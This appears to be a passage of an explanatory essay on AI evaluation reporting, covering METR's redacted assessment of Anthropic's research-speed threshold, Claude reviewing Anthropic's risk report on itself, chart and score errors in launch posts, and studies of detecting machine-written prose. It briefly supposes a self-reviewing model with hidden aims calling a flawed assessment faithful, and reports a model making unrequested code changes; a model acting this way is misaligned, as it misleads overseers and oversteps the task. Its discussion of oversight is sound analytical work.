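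Readers can check whether METR's conclusion fits the ranges it published, and can look for a similar bend in Epoch AI's public index, at least for released models. But they can't recalculate AECI, test the 80% estimate or examine METR's reasons for seeing no clear bottleneck ahead. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers have reasons to trust that judgement. METR controlled its own conclusions and took no payment, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also publicly criticized the August report, although it acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticizing redactions. These reasons don't replace the evidence, because METR found that much of the redacted material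 had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

Anthropic could give readers more information without publishing any methods. It could let METR state how many of the redacted indicators pointed to an acceleration above two, how many pointed to one below two, and how many were unclear. A second evaluator could also read the same material and publish an independent estimate. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

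### The threshold is met

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

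The policy allows this, since either observed or expected progress is enough. The rule makes sense because a company that waited for a clear measurement could be a model generation late. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, which doesn't have to say that its August statement was wrong if the threshold was met only on expectation. Outsiders can't test the expectation either, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts.

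One day later, in the review of the 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic decides such questions by "vibes". The published figures give this complaint some support. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and a card for a Haiku model had put it at about 1.7. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the threshold was met, and Anthropic had not told the public what speed-up would meet it.

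Still, judgement is unavoidable here. Even METR, which had far more data than the public, reached only a rough figure, and its team did not all agree on it. Readers can fairly ask Anthropic to write down in advance what forecast, over what period, would meet the threshold. They could then compare the forecast with what happened.

### Claude's review

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The section is in the chapter on misalignment, the danger that models act on aims their developers didn't intend, so it doesn't cover the dispute about research speed.

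The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code, and asked it whether its draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Its heading and text both identify Claude as the author, and Claude began by declaring the conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

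Claude called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Claude added that the decision to raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail.

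These criticisms are useful because outside readers would not otherwise have known that Anthropic could have described the redacted incident in a safer form. Claude also had access to a wider range of material than METR's October reviewers, who worked only from the internal report on the same chapter.

The praise is worth much less. Mythos 5 was one of the two models the chapter focused on, so it was reviewing an assessment of itself. If it had dangerous aims that Anthropic had missed, it would have had a reason to call the assessment faithful. Even without such aims, it might share blind spots with the models that Anthropic uses elsewhere in its safety work. Anthropic's own standard for outside evaluators includes independence from the company, which Claude can't meet, and disclosing the problem in a label doesn't remove it.

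Anthropic could test such a review by planting errors. It would remove known facts from several drafts, add misleading sentences to others and count how many of these errors Claude finds. Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious omission. If Claude finds 70% of planted omissions and raises no false alarms, a clean review lowers that chance to 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. If Claude finds only 20%, the chance falls only to about 26%. Running another company's model on the same drafts would show whether it catches omissions that Claude misses, though Anthropic would have to trust that model with its internal records.

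## Errors in charts and quotations

A reader can find some errors in evaluation reports in minutes by checking whether a chart's shapes match the numbers printed next to them. By contrast, METR needed eleven weeks of inside access to study Anthropic's claims about research speed.

### The GPT-5 charts

About five minutes into the GPT-5 launch livestream on August 7, 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, when it should have been more than twice as tall. The bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%.

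The 69.1% was the score of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the 52.8% was the score of GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have thought GPT-5 beat o3 even without it, when it was 16.3 points behind. With reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.9%, so it did lead o3 by 5.8 points, but the chart exaggerated that lead.

A second chart, half an hour into the livestream, compared how often the models deceived people in tests. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, which was labeled 47.4%. OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, so this time the error was in the label, which made GPT-5 look three times as deceptive as it was. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* wrongly describes the charts as making GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.

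Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called the episode a "mega chart screwup". His explanation on Reddit matches the two charts. He said the numbers on the coding slide were accurate but staff had got the bars wrong "overnight", and that on another slide they had got the numbers wrong.

Other faults create no visible contradiction. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) mentions a complaint, made the same week, that Anthropic had announced Claude Opus 4.1 without error bars. Without them, a chart can show every score accurately and still make a difference due to chance look real.

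### The Opus 5 graphic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, with a table of benchmark scores and several charts. In *Claude Opus 5*, a Hacker News thread that alvis started that day, one reader noticed that Anthropic had highlighted Opus 5 as the best model for agentic coding even though Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher.

This complaint is justified. The scores match those for FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks on which Opus 5 got 53.4% and Fable 5 got 53.5%, and Anthropic ranks Opus 5 second on it in the system card. Another reader replied that Opus 5 was almost ten points ahead on agentic coding, but that lead was on Frontier-Bench, a different benchmark. People will take a highlight in a table of scores to mean the highest score, even if, as others argued, a model with nearly the same score at half the price deserves to be called the best. A gap of 0.1 points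 on 150 tasks is much too small to matter, so highlighting both models, as the first reader suggested, would have been fair.

A chart of FrontierCode scores at five effort settings shows Opus 5 doing best at medium effort and worse above it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* (2026), thinks the chart's axis range makes this dip look more dramatic than it is. If so, the chart makes Anthropic's own model look worse than it should. The dip is real, because the benchmark penalizes unrequested changes. In an example from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, Opus 5 solved a task at low effort by changing one character, but at a higher setting it also reworked 34 lines around it. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task mostly fixed this, but the scores it published are from runs without that instruction.

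In another figure in the card, on the model's apparent welfare, Anthropic ended the axes below the maximum score and warned in the caption that this magnifies the differences between bars. Other charts could include a similar one-sentence warning.

One value alleged to be wrong turned out to be right. A reader of the Hacker News thread asked why Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a score of 55.7% on OSWorld 2.0 when the benchmark's makers had reported about 21%. Someone else found in the makers' paper that Opus 4.8 had fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The first reader then added a correction to the comment.

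The Frontier-Bench values are harder to sort out because there were two runs, one by Anthropic and one by Harbor, which also maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

| Model | Harbor's run | Anthropic's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 18.7% |

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's launch figures were 43.3%, 34.4%, 33.7% and 21.1%. Three of these match Harbor's run, but Fable 5's matches Anthropic's own. This could be a copying error or a rounding difference, and it doesn't affect any conclusions. The choice of run matters more for the comparison with OpenAI. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.9 points in Harbor's run, but by 6.9 in Anthropic's, where both models used the same harness. Vellum also mixes the runs, comparing Opus 5's 43.3% from Harbor's with Opus 4.8's 18.7% from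 Anthropic's.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have corrected the highlighting. A copy of *Introducing Claude Opus 5* from August 25, a month after the launch, has no changelog or correction note.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested that the errors happened because Anthropic's staff had trusted Claude too much. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't say in the launch post whether Claude helped make the graphic. A person filling in a table can also easily highlight the wrong cell.

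### The Mythos Preview corrections

In its first corrections to the Claude Mythos Preview card, logged on April 8, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The quotation had appeared in a chapter of impressions, where staff had collected striking or amusing outputs to convey the model's character.

One misattributed answer among thousands would hardly affect a benchmark score. But a chapter like this has few numbers, and a reader may remember the model by two or three good quotations. Outsiders had little chance of catching the mistake, since most couldn't use Mythos Preview and none could look up the original conversation unless Anthropic released it.

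Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that interviewed Mythos Preview to assess its welfare. Anthropic wrote that the new text reflects "the most recent version of their report", so the old text probably summarized an earlier version. According to hugobowne's summary, *Eleos AI Research*, Eleos found that the model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on questions about its welfare, and that it readily spoke as though it had experiences but usually hedged.

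The log lists the two sections where Eleos findings changed but doesn't give the old or new wording. Someone who had quoted the first version would need a saved copy to check whether the quotation was still accurate. The other corrections fixed two typos in model names and the confusing name of Anthropic's capability index. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, mentions further corrections on April 14.

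Readers also questioned charts that are not in the April 8 list. In *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader describes a chart of hallucination rates, or how often models make things up. Its caption suggested that Mythos Preview did this most, but its title and context suggested the opposite. The reader suspected a labelling mistake and worried that people and future models would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.6 flagged the same chart when the reader asked it to look for problems in the card's plots.

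Anthropic also mislabeled figures in three sections of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writing "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Only Fable 5 was open to everyone, so a wrong label could mislead readers about whether they could use the model that earned the score. Anthropic corrected the labels two days after publication. It also recorded that Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench at "high effort", not at "max effort" as first stated. That entry is more useful than the one about Eleos because it gives both the original and the corrected wording.

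### Changes without a log

OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra launch post on September 3, 2026, without telling readers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from copies in the Internet Archive.

| Score in the launch post | First copy | Later that afternoon | By the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
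| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but changes to Fable 5.1's score moved Astra's lead from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. Not every change helped OpenAI, as two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark.

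OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of available performance. Noise could explain why a coding score moved from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it is a poor explanation for two hallucination rates that fell and then returned to exactly their first values. That looks more like a switch between two sets of results. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the switch, but readers of the post could not tell.

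Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies that revise a test's score to report what changed about the test. This seems easy to do, since the staff who replace a number presumably know why.

Anthropic replaced a chart in its launch post for Claude Sonnet 5 and explained why. The first version showed Sonnet 5 trailing Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp, a web-search test. According to the changelog, Anthropic had used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5, and the new chart follows the method in the system card. In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach is suspicious of the change because the new chart is much more flattering.

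The suspicion is fair, but the changelog lets readers test it. They can check whether the method was already in the system card on launch day. If it was, Anthropic didn't invent it to rescue the chart. Readers could still ask whether the company would have looked as hard for a mistake that made Sonnet 5 look too good.

### What an error reveals about its cause

A wrong chart shows that nobody checked it well enough before publication, but it doesn't show how the error got there. The error in OpenAI's coding chart could have come from a tired employee's mistake, from a model that drew the bars badly, or from someone who wanted GPT-5 to look better. FlowingData notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it had made the charts with ChatGPT. Finding out what happened would take evidence such as the chart's code, its edit history or an account from the people who made it.

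Errors that favour a company are weak evidence that it made them on purpose. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company slants its charts deliberately. If deliberate errors always favour the company and accidental ones do so half the time, one favourable error raises that chance to 18%, and four independent errors that are all favourable raise it to 64%. But staff probably check more carefully when their own model looks bad, so the accidental errors that remain will tend to favour the company. If 80% of those accidental errors do, four favourable errors out of four raise the chance only to 21%.

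At these launches, the errors in the GPT-5 coding bars and the Opus 5 highlight made the companies look better, while the error in the deception label made GPT-5 look worse.

A dated public correction is better evidence and counts in the publisher's favour. A company that wants readers to keep believing something false has little reason to correct it, especially when nobody outside could have noticed the error, as with the Opus 4.6 quotation. The correction also gives critics something to quote, which the company could have avoided by editing silently.

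The number of entries in a corrections log is a bad measure of a company's carelessness. A company with ten published corrections may have made more mistakes than a company with none, or it may only have admitted more of them. The company deserves credit for how it handles errors it knows about, but fixing a label in one place doesn't make scores that nobody has rechecked more reliable.

### A five-minute check

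1. Compare the labels with the bars. Put the numbers in order and see whether the heights follow the same order. This alone would have caught both GPT-5 charts.

2. Find where the axis starts. If the chart doesn't show it, measure two bars. When the bar for the larger value *v* is *r* times as tall as the bar for the smaller value *w*, the axis starts at (*rw* − *v*) / (*r* − 1). Bars for 53.4 and 47.5 should differ in height by about 12%. If the first is twice as tall, the axis starts at 2 × 47.5 − 53.4 = 41.6.

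3. Recompute one difference or ratio from the text. In the Opus 5 launch post, Anthropic wrote that the model's score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 was three times as high as the next-best model's. The scores in the card are 30.2% and 7.8%, a ratio of 3.9, so here the company undersold its model.

4. Trace one number to its source. The 30.2% leads to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which lists a verified score of 30.16% at high effort, the only setting tested because time was short.

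5. Trace one quotation, preferably one with a public original. A reader can compare a company's summary of an outside review with the reviewer's own report, but usually can't trace a line that staff picked from a private conversation with a model.

6. Read the change log, and look for the number or quotation in question. If there is no log, compare the page with an archived copy from launch day. For GPT-6 Astra, one copy would not have been enough, because the hallucination rate was the same in the first version and the one online a day later.

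## How reliably readers and software recognise machine-written prose

Chart errors and odd prose can make readers suspect that a model produced a document. They usually point to tells, features of wording or structure that are more common in machine-written than in human-written text. A few experienced readers can identify machine-written news articles almost without error, and so can the best detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Neither has shown the same accuracy on long technical documents that many people have drafted and edited, such as system cards.

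### The 300-article experiment

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested whether readers could tell journalists' articles from articles by language models (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, 2025). They first hired five native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave each 60 articles. Four did little better than guessing, but the fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, identified nearly all the articles correctly.

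The team then looked for more people like the top scorer. Ten editors and writers who often used language models took a short test of five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five people passed, and four of them later judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the top scorer became the study's experts. They had no training in the task, and nobody told them which of their answers were wrong.

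The full experiment used 300 short English non-fiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle, which the readers didn't see. The articles were split into five batches of 60, two of which tested evasion. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. For the other, the team compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues, a tactic known as humanization.

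| Model that wrote half the batch | Machine articles the average expert caught | Human articles the average expert wrongly flagged | Machine articles the majority caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 30 of 30 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 29 of 30 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 74% | 7% | 30 of 30 |

The majority vote of the five experts misclassified one of the 300 articles and never labelled a human-written article as machine-written. The study also used the GPT-4o batch to select the experts, so the fairer figure is one error in the other 240 articles, which is still a very low error rate.

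Individual experts were less reliable. Across all five batches, four experts caught between 88% and 97% of the machine articles, and one caught only 59%. That expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The o1-pro articles had plenty of both, so the expert caught five of 30 in the plain o1-pro batch and none in the humanized one. Another expert caught almost all the machine articles but wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the humanized batch.

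Voting helps because different readers make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least three of them will be right 99% of the time. The experts looked at different things. Only one noticed that the models kept reusing certain names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another paid most attention to whether the quotations sounded natural. Someone reading a system card alone has no other readers to outvote their habitual mistakes.

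The experts explained every decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%. Vocabulary also misled them. When they wrongly flagged a human-written article, 31% of their explanations mentioned it, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial".

The four inexperienced readers flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written and about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. They were still fairly confident, at 4.0 on a five-point scale against 4.4 for the experts. They took any unusual word or a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. They also thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically, when the opposite is true. A reader with these habits would probably flag a carefully written system card,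 even if a person wrote it.

Four people are a small sample, but other evidence is consistent with their results. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide by volunteer editors, cites a 2025 study in which readers of German theses recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

Frequent chatbot use is not enough to make someone an expert at recognising machine-written prose. One of the four inexperienced readers used chatbots every day, though not for writing, and six of the ten experienced recruits failed to qualify. Russell and colleagues were looking for the upper limit of human ability, and they found it using news articles written by models from 2024. Commentators who say they can always recognise machine-written prose may be right, but they should first test themselves on texts of known origin.

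### Six common tells

Wikipedia editors wrote a guide for finding undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia publishes guide to spot AI-generated entries* lists three-part phrasing, promotional tone and overblown symbolism among the signs. The examples below are invented.

| Tell | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Stock vocabulary | "This robust evaluation underscores the crucial role of safeguards." | "The safeguards blocked 94 of 100 harmful requests." |
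| Forced contrast | "This isn't just a higher score. It's a new way of working." | "The score rose by four points." |
| Triplet | "The model is faster, safer and more reliable." | "The model is faster." (The company tested only speed.) |
| Inflated significance | "The release marks a pivotal moment in the evolution of coding tools." | "The company released the model on Tuesday." |
| Uniform structure | Every section opens with a claim, lists three points in bold and ends with a summary. | Sections differ in length and shape with their content. |
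| Compressed jargon | "The retry-gated eval path swallows the timeout delta." | "When a task ran out of time, the program started it again and didn't record the delay." |

Stock vocabulary is a poor sign that a system card was machine-written. The experts' list of suspicious words includes "delve" and "tapestry", which a technical writer can easily avoid, but also "robust", "critical", "significant" and "environment". Writers need words like these in a system card to describe critical software flaws, statistically significant differences and test environments, so counting them would make almost any honest card look machine-written.

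According to the Wikipedia editors, models inflate a subject's significance because they tend to produce statements that are common in their training data, so they replace unusual facts with praise that would suit many subjects. The "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". One Wikipedia article described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment". But press offices wrote like this long before chatbots existed, and a launch post is partly a press release.

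Uniform structure is just as ambiguous, because companies use templates on purpose. If every benchmark entry in a card has the same four parts, readers can compare entries more easily.

On August 20, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported that Claude Opus 5's writing style was the top complaint on two Reddit forums for Claude users. Developers said they couldn't read its compressed jargon. Anthropic added a "Concise" output style the same day.

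People call Claude's writing style "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng gives "load-bearing" and "gated on" as examples. The words come from technical fields, but Claude uses them unusually often and in very short statements of complicated relationships.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted how often language models' chats, coding sessions and essays used features that slow readers down, such as stacked nouns, rare word pairs and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("the function swallows the error"). They compared the models' text with human writing and with copies that a program had translated into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but replaces unusual wording. All nine leading or near-leading models used more rare word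 pairs and more inanimate subjects with such verbs than people did.

The human baselines are imperfect, since the chat baseline was film and television subtitles. The translated copies are better evidence. Round-trip translation changed some older models' text much less, so the results aren't just a side effect of translation.

Clark and colleagues suspect that the compressed style comes from training on mathematics and code, which rewards a right answer in few words whether or not a person can follow it. When they trained a model with a penalty for length, it began to favour compressed constructions, including kinds it hadn't been trained on. This shows that pressure to be brief can produce the style, but not that it did so in Claude. It also suggests that asking for shorter text may not help a reader who finds the writing too dense.

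The compression was weaker in essays than in chats and coding sessions. A system card is closer to an essay, so a model could draft one without much Claudish in it. But engineers who wrote their own sections might use "gated on" because it was already a term in their trade.

### Tells that fade or spread

A common feature of machine-written prose becomes a less reliable sign of it when models stop using that feature or people start using it themselves. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that people are using words common in ChatGPT's output, including "delve" and "meticulous", more often in everyday conversation. Deng now says "byte-identical" after long hours with coding agents. Someone who works at an AI company probably spends even more time reading model output, and may write like a model without using one.

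Claudish may already be fading. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5, released two months earlier, on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features, and clearly lower on eight of them. Opus 5.5 is therefore at least a partial exception to the Wikipedia editors' claim that human language is moving towards that of the models but not the other way round.

Their own list of the most common signs has also changed. By October 2026 it consisted of leftover Markdown (the symbols chatbots use for formatting), AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about the availability of sources, vague claims of connection, and stock phrases about media coverage. It did not include stock vocabulary in general. Leftover formatting symbols or a chatbot's reply to its user are much better evidence than style because a person has little reason to type them, though they show only that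 the text passed through a chatbot at some point.

Different companies' models also have different habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked several models to name the lab behind a text and explain their answers. The models associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It was much less accurate for the other eight labs, partly because it attributed most texts by some Chinese models to Claude or GPT.

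### Slop is a different complaint

Critics often use "slop" to mean generic, low-quality writing that seems to come from a machine. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 writers, journalists, linguists and other specialists what they meant by the word, and turned the answers into a taxonomy of seven faults. A text may say too little for its length, include irrelevant material, contain factual errors, show bias, or have poor structure, coherence or tone.

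Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to questions. The news articles came from Russell and colleagues' experiment, so people had written some of them. The editors mostly marked the same passages: between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, depending on the pair.

The editors hardly agreed on which whole texts were slop. The three pairs had Cohen's κ scores of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. κ can look too low when one label is rarer, and the editors labelled only about a third of the texts "slop", but a measure that corrects for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. Agreement was somewhat better on the news articles alone.

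The editors gave this overall verdict before they marked any passages, so it was a first impression. A critic who calls a system card slop is doing much the same, and another careful reader may disagree. Quoting the bad paragraph and naming its fault is more useful. Low density and irrelevance were among the strongest predictors of the label, and a human committee can write prose with both faults without using AI.

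Models were no better at recognising slop. Given the same guide as the human editors, GPT-5 labelled 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labelled 34%, and its agreement with them was close to chance.

### How detectors work

One family of detectors measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text's words are to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because a model wrote it by choosing likely words. Binoculars, an open-source detector, compares the predictions of two models. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero also measures burstiness, which is how much the surprise varies across the text. The weakness of this approach is that people also write predictable text, such as a methodology paragraph that a company reuses in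 every card.

Pangram, another commercial detector, is a neural network trained on human and machine writing. Its developers search for human texts that the current version wrongly flags and include them in further training, which reduces false positives.

A reader can also ask a general-purpose model whether a text is machine-written. This worked badly in the 2025 experiment: with the experts' guidebook in its instructions, GPT-4o caught 78% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. By late 2026 the best models had caught up with Pangram, according to Desai and colleagues, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents compared with Pangram's $376.

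General-purpose models also produce explanations for their verdicts, but these may not give the real reasons. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before 2022 as proof that a human wrote the text. When the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they repeated the same prompt.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

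Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to tools from 2023 and earlier. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a detector in 2019 with a claimed accuracy of 95%, that later tests gave much lower figures, and that the company withdrew newer versions as errors and biases came to light. These failures are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show how well current products work.

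Vendors now advertise almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98% accuracy for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% for GPTZero with 0.08% false positives. The vendors reported these scores themselves, as AI companies do in launch posts. Epoch AI ran its own test on the versions available in June 2026. Its human-written passages were about 500 words long and dated from before 2022, so no chatbot could have written them.

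| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, plain prompt | Missed when imitating an author | Missed when imitating a scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The advertised figures hold up for human text and for machine text from a plain prompt, but not for machine text that imitates a real author. To test imitation, Epoch AI showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages that Gemini wrote this way.

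Pangram did even better on human text in a much larger test. Desai and colleagues ran version 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English documents, and it flagged none as machine-written. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, which is a reason for some caution, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

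Cheaper detectors can be far less accurate. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram first among seven detectors, and found that Originality.ai too often labelled human text as machine-written. Saying that a detector flagged a text therefore means little unless the speaker names the product, the version and the threshold, which is the score at which the tool flags text. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text.

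Edited text is harder to recognise. Desai and colleagues tested models on texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the words, and the six best were right about the prose only 77% to 81% of the time. Part of the problem is how AI prose is defined. In some of these texts, editing changed a median of 2% of the words, but the test still counted them as AI prose. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on this group. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram's false-positive rate becomes high under some definitions of AI text, particularly those that don't depend on who or what produced the words.

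Counting the label "mixed" as a flag can also raise a detector's false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT, where nearly any flag is an error. Both tools rarely labelled these essays "AI". Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as a flag, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" counted and the confidence requirement was lowered. Neither tool returned "mixed" for any of Epoch AI's human passages, but those were by well-known writers, whose prose may be more distinctive than an applicant's.

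On technical prose, the leading detectors mostly err by missing machine text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 165 human-written passages from scientific papers. Weaker models can mistake human text for machine text. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), a small Claude Haiku model correctly classified 96% of untouched human reports but only 53% of untouched scientific abstracts.

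There is less evidence on non-native writers. Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, but readers can't tell how high a rate still is from a vendor's statement that it has fallen. Pangram also acknowledged a slight rise in false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. AI companies employ people from many countries, and the near-zero false-positive rates may not apply to a section that an engineer drafted in Chinese and then translated.

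### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong in half of its accusations if machine-written text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of machine-written passages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 passages are machine-written, it flags 99 of those and 9 of the 900 human passages, so 99 of its 108 flags are right, or about 92%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are machine-written, it flags 9.9 of those on average and 9.9 of the 990 human ones, so only 50% of its flags are right. In general,

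share of flags that are right = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of passages that are machine-written, t the share of machine passages the detector catches, and f the share of human passages it wrongly flags. The same formula works for human readers.

| Who or what raises the flag | Catches | Wrongly flags | Flags that are right if 1 in 10 is machine-written | If 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
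| Inexperienced reader | 57% | 52% | 11% | 1% |
| Average single expert | 87% | 6% | 63% | 14% |
| Five experts voting | 99% | 2% at most | at least 85% | at least 33% |
| Detector in the example | 99% | 1% | 92% | 50% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0.03% at most | at least 99.7% | at least 97% |

The "at most" figures are needed because a test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. When a judge makes no mistakes in n tries, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This is 2% for the experts' vote, with 150 human articles, and 0.03% for Pangram, with 9,687 documents.

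Those limits apply only to texts like the ones in the test. Desai and colleagues also ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and it flagged 0.5% of them as machine-written. Some of those may have been machine-written. But if 0.5% were Carbon's true false-positive rate on a new kind of text, and one passage in a hundred were machine-written, only about two-thirds of the passages it flagged would be machine-written.

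A second detector can help reduce false flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3%), about as many as one would expect if their errors were unrelated. At least one of the two must have wrongly flagged more than 5% of the pages. Agreement between two unrelated detectors is therefore much stronger evidence than one flag. A second detector helps less with misses, because machine text that escapes one detector is more likely to escape the other.

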